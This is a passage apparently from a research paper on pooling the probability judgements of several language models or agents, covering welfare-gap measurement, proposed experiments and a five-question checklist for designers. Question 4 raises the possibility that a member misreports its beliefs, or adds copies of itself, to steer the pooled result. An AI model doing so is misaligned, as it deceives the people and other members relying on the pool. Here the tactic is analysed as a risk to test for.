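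The welfare gap of Lee and colleagues is not easy to calculate from the same data, even though each model's sampled answers form a distribution. If a model never gives an answer that another model gives, its log-probability for that answer is minus infinity, and so is its welfare gap. For a linear pool, the members' average gap equals minus the conflict that CUSP measures, minus the average divergence from the pool to each member, so the groups with the most conflict would have an average loss at least as large as that conflict.

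Replacing the zeros with small numbers would make the gap finite, but its size would depend on the numbers chosen. If the pool gives the missing answer a probability of 0.3, replacing the zero with 0.0001 instead of 0.01 lowers the member's expected welfare by about 1.4 nats, while the members in the three-outcome example gained only 0.129. Applying the theorems to sampled answers would require far more than ten samples per model, or access to probabilities that are never zero.

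Some experiments track what each member gets. Desai and colleagues estimated the reward that each of two members still expected as their shared agent learned whose beliefs were right. Soumalias and colleagues compared simulated advertisers' results when they took part and when they did not. Neither experiment tested whether language models with different goals gain from pooling their beliefs. To test this directly, researchers would give several models different payoffs for the same outcomes, use the pooled distribution to choose an action, and record each model's payoff. They would then repeat the task with each model in sole control, with a coin toss deciding which model has control, and with no agreement.

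### A check before using the theorems

A designer who wants to know whether the results about benefit apply to a particular group can ask five questions.

1. Do the members share an outcome list? If their answers are free text, two people or models can group them separately and pool each version. If the pool's favourite changes, or a member's gain becomes a loss, the conclusion depends on the grouping and says little about the members.

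2. Who sets the weights? Past accuracy is a good basis for weights on forecasts, but it doesn't justify giving a member's goals more influence. The designer should also try slightly different weights, since a small change was enough to turn one member's gain into a loss in the three-outcome example.

3. Do the members have separate stakes? If they all want only the right answer, the designer can ignore the welfare theorems and compare the pool with the best single model on questions with known answers. If their interests differ, each needs a utility function that the designer has specified separately from its probabilities.

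4. Can a member misreport? One way to find out is to hold the other reports fixed and search for the report that gives one member the result it likes best. If that report isn't the honest one, the group needs a different rule or a payment, and the designer should check whether copies of a member can gain extra weight as well.

5. What would each member do alone? Sole control is the right comparison only for a member that could really have it. For the others, the comparison should be whatever would happen without an agreement. The designer should also let each member improve its own policy first, for example by sampling at a lower temperature. If that gives the member as much as the composite does, it has no need of the other members.
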